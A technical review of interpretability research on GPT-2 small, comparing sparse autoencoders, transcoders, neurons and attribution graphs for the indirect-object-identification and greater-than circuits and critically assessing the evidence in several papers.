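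One hypothesis is that the late layers need many rare features. A feature for "the name Mary comes next" is useful only with Mary, and the SAE would need a similar feature for every other name. Each of these would have fewer training examples than a feature for "this token is a repeat", which is useful with any name. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the name-specific features are too rare for the SAEs to learn reliably, and hope that larger or better-trained SAEs will capture them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

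They have a separate hypothesis for the rise in the logit difference. The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, normally lower the logit of the name they attend to. If the SAEs lack the features for this, their reconstructions would remove that suppression and the logit difference would go up. The layer 10 SAE does have features that suppress words from earlier in the text, and at least one of them comes mainly from head 10.7, so it captures some of this behaviour. It might still lack the features that matter for the names in IOI prompts. Restoring the real outputs of the two heads, while leaving the rest of the reconstruction in place, would test this directly.

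Better SAEs for the attention layers still wouldn't give a complete circuit. Kissane and colleagues built a tool that traces a feature back through earlier attention layers, which works because a head's output is a linear function of its input once its attention pattern is fixed. The tool has to stop at an MLP, whose output isn't linear in its input. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small can't do IOI without the MLPs after the first layer, so the tool can't trace part of the computation.

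## Transcoder features in the greater-than circuit

The greater-than circuit performs its comparison in the MLPs, so a tool that can't trace through MLPs would miss the circuit's most important step. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this limit by substituting a transcoder for each MLP in GPT-2 small, then re-examined MLP 10.

### Attribution from one feature to another

A transcoder feature is active when the dot product of its encoder direction with the MLP's input, plus a bias, is above zero. This input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so each component's share of the feature's activation is the dot product of its output with the encoder direction.

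If the earlier component is itself an MLP, its transcoder splits the output further into decoder directions, each scaled by a feature's activation. Feature $i$ in layer $l$ then contributes the following to feature $i'$ in a later layer $l'$ at the same token:

$$\underbrace{z^{(l,i)}}_{\text{changes with the prompt}}\ \underbrace{\Big(f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)}\cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}\Big)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

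Here $z$ is the earlier feature's activation, $f_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, and $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the later feature's encoder direction.

Suppose the earlier feature's decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the later feature's encoder direction is (2, 1). Their dot product is 2 on every prompt. If the earlier feature's activation is 3 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, it contributes 6 to the later feature on the first and 1 on the second. Suppose the later feature also has a bias of −4 and receives no other input. Its activation is then 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, although the formula still gives a contribution of 1 on the second. For this reason, Dunefsky and colleagues assume in the derivation that the later feature is active.

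SAEs don't allow this separation, because the connection between two SAE features on either side of an MLP changes from prompt to prompt. An experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether a feature for English surnames would do the same. With transcoders, a researcher can rank earlier features by their dot products with the later one and see whether a feature for English surnames ranks high.

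A large dot product shows only that one feature could activate another. The two features might never be relevant to the same text, in which case the model never uses the connection. We also need the activation term to determine what happened on a particular prompt.

To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature and work backwards. They compute the contributions to it from all earlier features, attention heads and token embeddings, keep the largest few, and repeat the calculation for each of those. They then merge the resulting paths into one graph. They treat layer normalisation as multiplication by a constant, as Makelov and colleagues did for attention heads. The search keeps only the strongest paths at each step, so it can miss an effect that many weak paths produce together.

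### Attribution through an attention head

In the greater-than task, the start year and the prediction are at different positions, so the path has to go through an attention head. Let $\alpha$ be the head's attention weight from the receiving position to the earlier one, which the method takes as given, and let $W_{OV}$ be the matrix that describes how the head transforms what it copies. The contribution becomes

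$$\alpha\, z^{(l,i)}\,\Big(\big(W_{OV}^{\top} f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}\big)\cdot f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)}\Big)$$

Through this head, the later feature responds to the direction $W_{OV}^{\top} f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}$. If that direction is (0.5, 1), its dot product with the decoder direction in the earlier example is 1.1. With an activation of 3 and an attention weight of 0.8, the contribution is 0.8 × 3 × 1.1 = 2.64.

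### De-embeddings

The same calculation can start from the vocabulary. If $W_E$ contains the embedding of every token, the vector

$$W_E^{\top} f_{\text{enc}}^{(l,i)}$$

has one entry for each token, which gives that token's direct effect on the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues call this vector a de-embedding. For one feature in layer 0, the tokens with the highest scores were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for Eastern European surnames. They found this pattern without running the model on any text.

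De-embeddings are most useful in layer 0, where features tend to respond to single tokens. A feature in layer 10 depends mostly on the outputs of earlier layers, so its direct connection to the embeddings may be a poor guide to when it is active. For such features, researchers can look at the de-embeddings of the layer 0 features that feed into them.

### How well the method predicts what a feature does

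Dunefsky and colleagues tested how reliable these tools are when the answer isn't known in advance. For nine features from layer 8, the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, they used circuits and de-embeddings to guess what each feature responded to, and only then read the texts that activated it. They counted five guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one success, they identified a feature for semicolons in academic citations from its connections to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. In another, they correctly concluded that a feature was largely uninterpretable.

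These studies also found a case where transcoders computed something different from the MLPs. One feature responded to "caught" as a participle. In the original model, its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00. The feature still activated more strongly on the participle, but most of the difference was gone. A circuit traced through these transcoders would show how the model recognises the word "caught" but could easily miss how it recognises that the word is a participle.

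### The greater-than study

Dunefsky and colleagues first ran the backward search on one greater-than prompt. It gave high attributions to features in MLP 10, which earlier features activated through head 9.1. This result agrees with the hand-mapped circuit. The agreement is informative because every MLP had a transcoder, so the search could have led to other layers, although the result comes from a single prompt.

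They then generated all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and ranked the features of MLP 10 by how much their activations varied across the prompts. A feature that helps with the comparison should vary, because the correct answers change with the start year.

To find out which start years activate a feature, they looked for layer 0 features that connect to it through head 9.1. The high-variance features had strong connections from layer 0 features whose top de-embeddings were two-digit numbers. This was true both when they used activations from the prompts and when they used only the weights. The weights-only result is more impressive because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, and nothing in the weight calculation refers to years or to this task.

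They combined these connections into a score for every possible start year. For feature $j$ in MLP 10, let $T_j$ be the ten layer 0 features with the strongest weight-based connections to it, and let $e_y$ be the embedding of the two-digit token $y$. The score is

$$\text{score}_j(y)=\sum_{i\in T_j}\Big(\big(W_{OV}^{9.1}\big)^{\top} f_{\text{enc}}^{(10,j)}\cdot f_{\text{dec}}^{(0,i)}\Big)\Big(e_y\cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(0,i)}\Big)$$

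The first bracket is the strength of the connection through head 9.1, and the second is the token's de-embedding score for the layer 0 feature. A high total means that $y$ should activate feature $j$ if head 9.1 attends to it.

To measure the feature's effect on the answer, Dunefsky and colleagues used direct logit attribution, projecting the feature's decoder direction onto the vocabulary to see how much it raises or lowers the logit of each two-digit year. Hanna and colleagues had applied the same kind of projection to the output of the whole layer.

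Each of the three features with the highest variance raises the logits of years after the start years where it scores highest, and lowers the logits of years before them. For example, a feature might respond to start years in the thirties, raise the logits of the forties onwards, and lower those of the twenties and earlier. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that a small set of such features, each covering its own range of years, approximately performs the comparison in MLP 10.

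This account is plausible and simple. However, the transcoder study rescaled and shifted the scores to fit them on the same graphs as the logit effects, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The scores also cover only the direct route from layer 0 through head 9.1 to MLP 10. Hanna and colleagues found that MLP 10 relies heavily on the MLPs before it, and the transcoder study didn't analyse features in MLPs 8, 9 or 11.

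A feature for start years in the thirties can distinguish 1734 from 1737 only if its activation differs between them. The sharp jump in probability around the start year shows that the model does distinguish them to some extent. Several overlapping features could produce this jump together, but three features aren't enough to show that they do.

### Keeping a few features or a few neurons

If transcoder features are better units than neurons, MLP 10 should need fewer of them. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked the features and neurons separately by variance across the 100 prompts. For each $k$ from 1 to 100, they kept the top $k$ units of each type, set the rest to zero, and measured the average probability difference.

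With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features did better than neurons. A few features recovered most of the original model's performance, and matching them took many more neurons. Replacing MLP 10 with the full transcoder didn't recover all of the performance, whereas keeping all 3,072 neurons reproduces the original model.

Performance fell sharply when the 24th feature, tc10[5315] (feature 5315 in the transcoder for MLP 10), was added. Its direct effect is much flatter than that of the top three features, raising all the two-digit years by about the same amount. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this might explain the drop. They also plotted the results without this feature, which changes the curve from 24 units onwards. Since they removed it after seeing the drop, the new curve is a best case for the transcoder.

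The suggested explanation doesn't quite work. Their metric applies a softmax to the logits of the two-digit years alone, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves a softmax unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{x_y+c}}{\sum_{y'} e^{x_{y'}+c}}=\frac{e^{x_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{x_{y'}}}$$

If tc10[5315] raised every year equally, it would have no direct effect on the score, so the damage would have to come from something else. The feature could change what layer 11 computes, or it could be large enough that the final layer normalisation shrinks the useful differences between years. Small differences in how much it raises each year could also matter. Removing the feature while holding the input to layer 11 fixed would distinguish the first possibility from the other two.

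Ranking units by variance raises a broader doubt about the comparison, because variance measures how much a unit's activation changes but not whether the change affects the answer. A neuron with a large variance would rank high even if its output direction were irrelevant, and one with a strong effect on the years might miss the top 100 because its variance is small. Hanna and colleagues ranked neurons by the effect of patching them and found that the summed output of the top ten gave a rough greater-than. Keeping neurons in that order might close much of the gap. Features could also benefit from a better ranking, so the study doesn't show which units would perform better if both were chosen well.

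Setting units to zero may also affect transcoder features and neurons differently. A transcoder feature is off most of the time, so zero is an ordinary value for it, and the transcoder's decoder bias can supply the layer's usual output. Neurons in GPT-2 small are seldom exactly zero, so even when the test keeps 100 neurons, it removes the usual contribution of the other 2,972. Mean ablation would keep this contribution and show how much of the neurons' poor performance comes from losing it.

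The probability difference is also a lenient score, because a model that always answered 99 would average 0.98 on these 100 prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues do not report how sharp the cutoff is in their ablations, so a few features with coarse ranges could score well and still blur the cutoff.

### What the features add to the neuron-level account

The transcoder study confirms several parts of the hand-mapped circuit by a different method. MLP 10 is important, head 9.1 carries information about the start year to it, and MLP 10's output makes years after the start year more likely. The weight-based connections support the role of head 9.1 particularly well, because they link two-digit tokens to features in MLP 10 without relying on the task's prompts.

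The neuron and transcoder accounts of the comparison inside MLP 10 describe the same algorithm in different units. In both, the layer adds up fixed patterns of logits, each weighted according to the start year. A transcoder feature, like a neuron, can only scale one fixed output direction, so no single feature or neuron can compute greater-than. If the ablation results hold up under a fairer test, the features describe the sum with fewer terms than the neurons do.

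The new finding is that the range of start years that activates a feature lines up with the point where the feature's effect on the logits changes sign. Both come from weights. The patching experiments had shown that the layer's total output has the right shape for each start year. The features suggest how the layer might build that shape from interpretable parts.

This evidence is mostly descriptive. Dunefsky and colleagues kept the top features and measured the result, but they didn't activate a feature for the thirties on a prompt with a start year in the seventies to see whether the cutoff moved. That would test the range account directly.

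### Transcoder features that copy neurons

The case for transcoders assumes that neurons are poor units of analysis. Two papers from 2026 challenge this assumption. One, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. On a standard benchmark for subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour.

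Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, then asked what transcoders had learned that wasn't already in the neurons. They compared the weights of transcoder features with those of individual neurons, using 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of the same neuron. Their threshold for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular.

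These models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation depends on the product of two dot products with the input. A neuron can therefore be strongly positive on one kind of input and strongly negative on another. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units, each with its own input direction. They also keep only the most active neurons at each token, usually 32 to 128, so that the neurons are about as sparse as transcoder features.

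Neuron features made up a small share of most dictionaries but a large share of the active features. The table gives their share in six of the transcoders at the 0.6 threshold. The first two columns of figures are for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The last two are for features in attribution graphs pruned to 25 features per token.

| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Share of graph features, early third of layers | Share of graph features, late third of layers |
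|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 16% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 15% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 15% | 72% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% | 27% | 46% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 22% | 53% |

The size of the effect depends on the layer and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the share of activations, averaged over the second half of each model's layers, ranges from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders and is below half for six of them. Even so, someone reading the late layers of one of these graphs will often be looking at a feature that largely duplicates a single neuron.

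### Are the remaining features real?

Shabalin and Piotrowski also make the stronger claim that only neuron features have a stable counterpart in the MLP, and that we may therefore learn little from the rest of the dictionary about how the layer computes.

One test compares the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output coordinate changes in response to a small change in each input coordinate. If the transcoder computed its output in the same way as the MLP, the two Jacobians should be similar. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, their cosine similarity was about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same figure, while all the other features together gave only about 0.05.

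This matters for the method used for greater-than because a weight-based connection is informative only if the transcoder responds to its input much as the MLP does. In this layer, this similarity comes almost entirely from copied neurons. But the test covers only small changes to the input, so it doesn't show how the features behave under larger interventions.

Another test asks whether a transcoder trained again from a different random start learns the same features. The results depend on how it was trained:

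- For a TopK transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 features recurred, and 7,600 of these were neuron features.
- With a million features, 22,000 recurred, and 10,500 were neuron features.
- JumpReLU transcoders keep a feature only when its value exceeds a learned threshold. With about 262,000 features, one of these had 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features in total.

At least four-fifths of the recurring features in the JumpReLU case therefore don't match any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they can't explain these features. They are a serious exception to the stronger claim, because a feature that recurs across training runs is unlikely to be an accident of the starting point.

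Comparing features with their random starting directions showed a similar difference. In TopK transcoders, the features that didn't match neurons often stayed close to where they began, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. In the JumpReLU transcoder tested, most active features had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

### The arithmetic circuit

The closest case to greater-than is addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues had already traced addition to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, and setting those neurons to zero reduced accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream. They found 87 in the widest published transcoder, of which 63 closely matched a neuron's output direction and the other 24 matched less well.

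Ablating all 87 features reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and ablating only the 63 close matches reduced it to 75.2%. Ablating only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, from which Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that they are artefacts of incomplete training.

The first two numbers are evidence for the opposite. If the ablations were equally strong, removing the 24 features along with the 63 took accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%. The weaker group may act as a backup that matters only when the close matches are gone, like the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. The experiment shows that copied neurons play an important part in the transcoder's account of addition, but not that the other features are irrelevant.

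### How much of the case for transcoders survives

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a simplified model still makes the same predictions. They kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear map to correct each layer's output. The resulting models had a lower KL divergence from the original than the transcoder versions did. Without the correction, the pruned-neuron version of Gemma 3 4B did badly. The comparison favours neurons because the correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, while the published transcoders apparently got no comparable adjustment.

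Transcoders reconstructed the MLPs' outputs more accurately in the same experiments. They were also much better at representing specific two-word phrases such as "social security". For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature in Gemma 3 4B contained the phrase, compared with 0% for neurons. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones were harder.

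Some features also combine neurons in a useful way. On a prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B were active, but none was specific to red. One also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had features that responded only to "red", and their decoder directions were approximately sums of four neurons' output directions. This is what researchers hoped transcoders would do, but it is a single example.

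In GPT-2 small, MLP neurons share one advantage that transcoders have over SAEs. The MLPs aren't gated, so each neuron has one input direction and one output direction. An earlier neuron's contribution to a later neuron's input is therefore its activation multiplied by a fixed dot product, as with transcoder features, but using neurons introduces no approximation error. The case for transcoders over neurons then rests on needing fewer units and on those units being easier to understand. Dunefsky and colleagues tested the first point on greater-than with an imperfect comparison. For the second, they compared transcoder features with SAE features rather than neurons, and found 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features.

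Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test GPT-2 small, so their percentages don't carry over to the features in MLP 10. Those features may also include copies of neurons, because MLP 10 is the second-last MLP in the model and neuron features are generally more common in later layers. Its transcoder also has 24,576 features, eight for every neuron, so there is room for many copies. But if the leading features were simple copies of the leading neurons, keeping a few neurons should have worked about as well as keeping a few features. It worked worse, which is some evidence that the features combine several neurons, although the choice of ranking and zero ablation could have produced the same gap. Comparing the encoder and decoder directions of the top features with the weights of the layer's 3,072 neurons would show whether the features are copies, without any new training.

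## Feature-by-feature circuit graphs of IOI and greater-than

The transcoder study of greater-than followed the strongest paths into a few features of MLP 10. Several teams have tried to map the whole computation on a prompt, from input to answer, as a graph of features. Greater-than suits this approach fairly well because the comparison happens in MLPs. IOI is harder because the model selects between the two names by changing where its attention heads attend, and most feature graphs treat attention patterns as fixed.

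### What a feature graph contains

Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* introduced a type of feature circuit graph called the attribution graph. The method replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the input of one MLP and helps reconstruct the outputs of that MLP and all later ones, so a signal that persists through several layers may need only one feature. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the nodes as the prompt's token embeddings, the active features and the target logit. An edge is the direct linear effect of one node on another.

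The transcoder's error terms also enter the graph as nodes. These error nodes can affect later features, but their contents are uninterpretable. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence from the token embeddings to the target logit that passes through no error nodes.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, built an earlier kind of graph for GPT-2 small. They used SAEs to decompose the word embeddings and attention outputs, and an ordinary transcoder for each MLP. On a given prompt, with attention frozen, an active feature is a weighted sum of its inputs, as in the transcoder study of greater-than, so a single backward pass gives every node's contribution to the answer. For a node $v$ with activation $a_v$ and an output $t$ with value $a_t$, this attribution score is

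$$\text{attr}_{v,t}=a_v\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v}$$

To prune the graph, Ge and colleagues first remove all the error terms, since nobody can interpret them, and then remove low-scoring features with a procedure they call Hierarchical Attribution. Suppose the threshold is 1, and an early feature affects the answer only through five later features, which have no other input and score 0.4 each. The early feature scores 2. The usual method computes all the scores before pruning, so it removes the five later features but keeps the early one, which no longer connects to anything. Hierarchical Attribution works backwards from the answer and prunes as it goes. When it removes the five later features, it also stops their gradients, so the early feature's score falls to 0 and the method removes it too.

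The resulting graph has no stranded nodes, but in this example it omits a contribution twice as large as the threshold. Across 20 IOI prompts and 30 thresholds, Hierarchical Attribution still recovered more of the logit than the usual method with the same number of nodes.

The team evaluates a pruned graph by adding up the scores of the nodes that have no inputs, such as the word embeddings. Because the graph is linear, this sum equals the value of the output that the graph reproduces. This requires no ablation, so the backup name movers can't take over and distort the result. But the sum can't show what GPT-2 small would do with the features removed.

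The pruning rule removes every node with a score below the threshold, including all nodes with negative scores. If two features contribute 6 and −2 to the logit for "Mary", the full graph gives 4 and the pruned graph gives 6. In IOI, this rule alone would remove the negative name movers, which lower that logit.

### The IOI graph on two prompts

Ge and colleagues applied the method to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" and to the same sentence with the first two names swapped. They report strong consistency with the hand-mapped circuit. The table compares the heads they list with those Wang and colleagues found.

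| Step | Heads in the feature graphs | Heads in the hand-mapped circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Record the previous word | 2.2, 3.2, 4.1 | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Detect the repeated name by induction | 5.5, 6.9 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 |
| Detect the repeated name directly | None listed | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 |
| Steer the name movers | 7.3, 7.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Copy the name | 9.6, 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |

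Seven of the ten heads in the feature graphs match the known circuit, and one of the other three, head 4.1, may be a misprint for 4.11, which is in the circuit. The order of the steps also matches, except that the duplicate-token heads are missing from the graphs. This is good agreement for a method that could have selected any of the 144 heads. However, it is based on two prompts, and the researchers already knew the circuit when they interpreted the features.

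The more interesting result is that the two prompts use the same heads but completely different features:

| Place in the prompt | "When John and Mary went…" | "When Mary and John went…" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Second name in an "A and B" pair | First mention of an important name or object |
| Word after the first "John" | "and" | "went", with a record of an earlier "A and B" pair |
| Second "John" | "and" followed the earlier John | An "A and B" pair came before the word after John |
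| END | Retrieve the name after "and" | Retrieve the important name mentioned first |

The causal tests by Kissane and colleagues did not show how information about "and" reaches "went" when Mary comes first. The graph suggests that an earlier attention layer collects information from several previous words, mainly "and", and records at "went" that a pair of names has just appeared.

The two routes work differently. GPT-2 small reads from left to right, so when it processes "Mary" in "When Mary and John", it hasn't reached "and" and can't mark Mary as the name before that word. Ge and colleagues conclude that the model marks her as an important entity and retrieves her on that basis. If so, another prominent name earlier in the text should compete with Mary. They note that such a name could itself be a correct answer, but they don't report a test of this prediction.

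They describe their interpretation as non-rigorous and acknowledge that a graph for one input may not generalise. The feature names are also partly a matter of judgment. For example, the description of the "important entity" feature came from GPT-4. The graphs are a detailed hypothesis about two prompts, and only the part about "and" has much causal support from elsewhere.

### Frozen attention leaves out the choice of name

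For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", a graph with frozen attention has a path from the word "Mary" through name mover 9.9 to the logit for "Mary". Another path runs from "John" through the same head to the logit for "John", but it is weaker because the head attends less to "John". The graph correctly shows that the head copies "Mary", but it doesn't show why the head attends to that word.

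In a made-up example, head 9.9 gives Mary an attention weight of 0.59 and John 0.10, and adds five times that weight to each name's logit. Its contribution to the logit difference is 5 × (0.59 − 0.10) = 2.45. Suppose the S-inhibition heads alone cause the difference in attention. If we remove their features from the model, the two attention scores become equal, both weights become 0.40, and the contribution falls to 0. If we remove the same features from the frozen graph, the weights don't change, so the contribution stays at 2.45.

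The S-inhibition heads can still appear in a frozen graph through any effect their output has on the logits, either directly or through later MLPs. But their main role is to change the name movers' queries, and the graph has no edge for that. The graph could have a replacement score of 1, with no influence passing through error nodes, and still leave out this step, which decides the answer.

Ge and colleagues added a second stage to address this limitation. After finding the important heads in the frozen graph, they split each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, much as Makelov and colleagues did with supervised vectors. They can then trace the features in the most important pairs back through the frozen graph and repeat the process for the next head. The features that steer the name movers enter the IOI account at this stage because they help explain the name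 movers' attention.

The decomposition is exact apart from the error terms, but it is very large. The averages they report for their SAEs and transcoders in layers 0 to 8 add up to about 1,360 active features at each position on ordinary text. A single attention score in layer 9 is therefore a sum over about 1.8 million pairs of features. They don't report how much of the name movers' scores their chosen pairs explain.

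A large contribution to a score may also have no effect on which name the model chooses. If one pair raises Mary's score by 3 and a similar pair raises John's by 3, the two effects cancel, so the analysis has to compare the two names' scores.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) also traces attention scores on IOI in GPT-2 small. It expresses a head's inputs in a new basis, in which a small set of earlier heads usually explains what the head does. These sets generally include the heads that earlier research had linked to that head. An edge in the resulting graph is the direct causal effect of one head on another head's attention score, the type of edge that a frozen graph lacks. However, the nodes are whole heads, not dictionary features.

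More recent methods bring features and attention together, though their demonstrations concern other tasks or models:

- Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add the results to attribution graphs.
- *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention heads with many smaller, sparsely active units. It reused the feature-pair method on a two-layer model and obtained a clear graph of induction.
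- Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs that combine these smaller attention units with transcoders, for the model Qwen3-1.7B.
- *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from identified features and measures how much remains unexplained. Its examples are heads that select items by category and features that bind items together.

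*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token, without training a dictionary. Any of these methods could in principle supply the missing step in an IOI graph. A direct test would be to remove the features a method identifies in the S-inhibition heads' output and check whether the name movers' attention shifts from Mary to John.

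### A greater-than graph with cross-layer transcoders

Freezing attention leaves out less of the computation in greater-than than in IOI. The important heads attend to the start year whatever its value, and only the information they move from it changes. A graph with frozen attention can therefore include the comparison itself.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied circuit tracing to the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 49,152 features per layer and built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Many features connected the token "11" to the final position, with most of the activity in later layers. This agrees with the general route in the hand-mapped circuit.

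They then took the 16 features with the strongest attributions to each of the ten most likely answers. To see what these features do, they ran about 100 prompts with different start years and measured how much each feature raised or lowered the logit of every possible end year. The table lists some of the features they judged especially clear or interesting.

| Feature | Start years that activate it | Effect on the end year |
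|---|---|---|
| 425104 | No clear dependence | Favours years above 12, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | Favours years from about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Favours years around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Favours low years over high ones |
| 399423 | Odd years | Favours even years over odd ones |
| 475549 | Mostly years ending in 1 | Favours years ending in 2 |

Feature 461858 resembles the features that Dunefsky and colleagues found in MLP 10, each of which covers a range of start years. Feature 425104 has the strongest attribution to the answer "18", but it doesn't resemble them. It favours 62 even when the start year is 90, so it favours late years regardless of the start year and can't be comparing the two numbers.

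The prompt may explain why this feature ranked so high. With a start year of 1711, 88 of the 100 possible two-digit endings are correct, so a general preference for late years helps. That preference would be much less useful with a start year of 1780. Goodfire acknowledges that combining several prompts might remove such distractors and give a circuit closer to the hand-mapped one.

Feature 399423 is active in ordinary text before the second half of a contrast, such as "pros and cons", so the team interprets it as an abstract feature for opposition or parity. Nothing like it appears in the hand-mapped circuit, but the original experiments would probably have missed it. Hanna and colleagues compared the total probability of all later years with that of all earlier ones, and a preference for even years mostly cancels out in those totals. Their corrupted prompts also used the odd start year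 01, so on prompts with odd start years the feature would be active both before and after patching. The feature may help the model pick a particular year without helping it satisfy "greater than".

Agreement on location is hard to judge. If the features are numbered layer by layer, as the one feature with a stated layer suggests, every feature the team describes in detail is in layers 7 to 9. In the hand-mapped circuit, MLP 10 has the largest direct role. Both results can be right, because a cross-layer feature in layer 8 also helps reconstruct the output of MLP 10. Cross-layer features make the graph more compact, but they weaken the comparison with a map that assigns each step to a layer.

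The evidence is also descriptive, since Goodfire didn't report ablating the features to see whether the model's answers changed. For several features, the effect on the logits didn't match the texts that activated them most strongly, and Goodfire could only speculate about why.

### Ten graphs in a GPT-2 with sparse attention

Even a good feature graph can be hard to connect to attention heads, because the edge between two features may combine the effects of dozens of heads. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* by adding a gate to every attention connection between two positions and training GPT-2 further to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss close to the original. On average, 0.22% of the connections stayed active, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50.

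Researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on both the ordinary and the sparse model, and compared ten pruned attribution graphs from IOI, greater-than and two other kinds of task. For each edge, they measured how much of its weight disappeared when they blocked the paths through one head, or through one key-query pair (a single connection between two positions within a head). They then counted how many heads or pairs it took to account for 90% of the total. On average, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads.

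The graphs are much simpler, and analysing one takes several minutes instead of several hours, because a closed connection contributes exactly zero and needs no calculation. But the averages combine all the tasks, so they don't show how much simpler the IOI graphs became. They also don't show whether the remaining heads are the right ones, since a small graph can still omit a step.

The closest evidence about agreement comes from a separate patching experiment, in which Draye and colleagues ranked the heads in both models by their importance for IOI and greater-than. They found that the top $k$ overlapped by about 40% to 50%. This is hard to interpret because they don't give the value of $k$, and two random sets of $k$ heads out of 144 would share a fraction $k/144$ on average. For example, the ordinary model needed 61 heads on a copying task, and random sets of that size would share 42%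 on average.

The researchers also compare two models with each other, rather than with the published circuits. They regard the differences as expected because they wanted training to reorganise the computation into simpler pathways. That is a reasonable aim for building interpretable models, but it means a clean IOI graph in the sparse model wouldn't necessarily describe ordinary GPT-2 small.

Sparse attention could still help with the frozen-attention gap, because it leaves few attention scores to explain. In the team's example, "The opposite of 'large' is", five key-query pairs in the sparse-attention model carried 80% of the effect from features for "large" to the answer "small", whereas the ordinary model needed more than forty heads. Features for "opposite" and "large" determined the keys, and features for text in quotation marks or brackets mainly determined the queries. The team didn't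 report the same analysis for the name movers' queries in IOI.

### An attempt at complete explanations with SAE edges

Even if a graph agrees with a known circuit, someone might not have been able to work out the circuit from the graph alone. In a LessWrong post, David describes trying to explain GPT-2 small's predictions on everyday prompts as explicitly as pseudocode would, using SAE features and the edges between them.

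The method, adapted from earlier research on sparse feature circuits, scores each feature by multiplying its activation by the derivative of the model's loss with respect to that activation. An edge estimates how much of an earlier feature's effect passes through a later one. If feature A affects C both directly and through B, the edge from A to C must exclude the part that goes through B, which would otherwise be counted twice.

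On five prompts, David checked whether the highest-scoring feature at the end of the graph promoted the word the model predicted. He counted two successes: a closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted surnames that go with Michael. For a song lyric that continues with "hello", it promoted computer code.

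Even in the two successful cases, the strongest edges led back to features whose meaning he couldn't identify or that seemed to represent casual exclamations. Some of the same features appeared in both graphs, although the predictions had little in common. He therefore judged the attempt a failure. The graphs sometimes identified a relevant feature or layer, but they didn't explain why the model had produced that feature.

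The sample is small, with five prompts and one final feature for each. His standard is also strict, since a feature for surnames that follow "Michael" is part of a sensible explanation. None of the prompts has a known circuit, so the result can't show whether the method lost steps that the model uses or those steps are just hard to interpret. It does show that the IOI graphs may be readable largely because researchers knew in advance which steps to look for.

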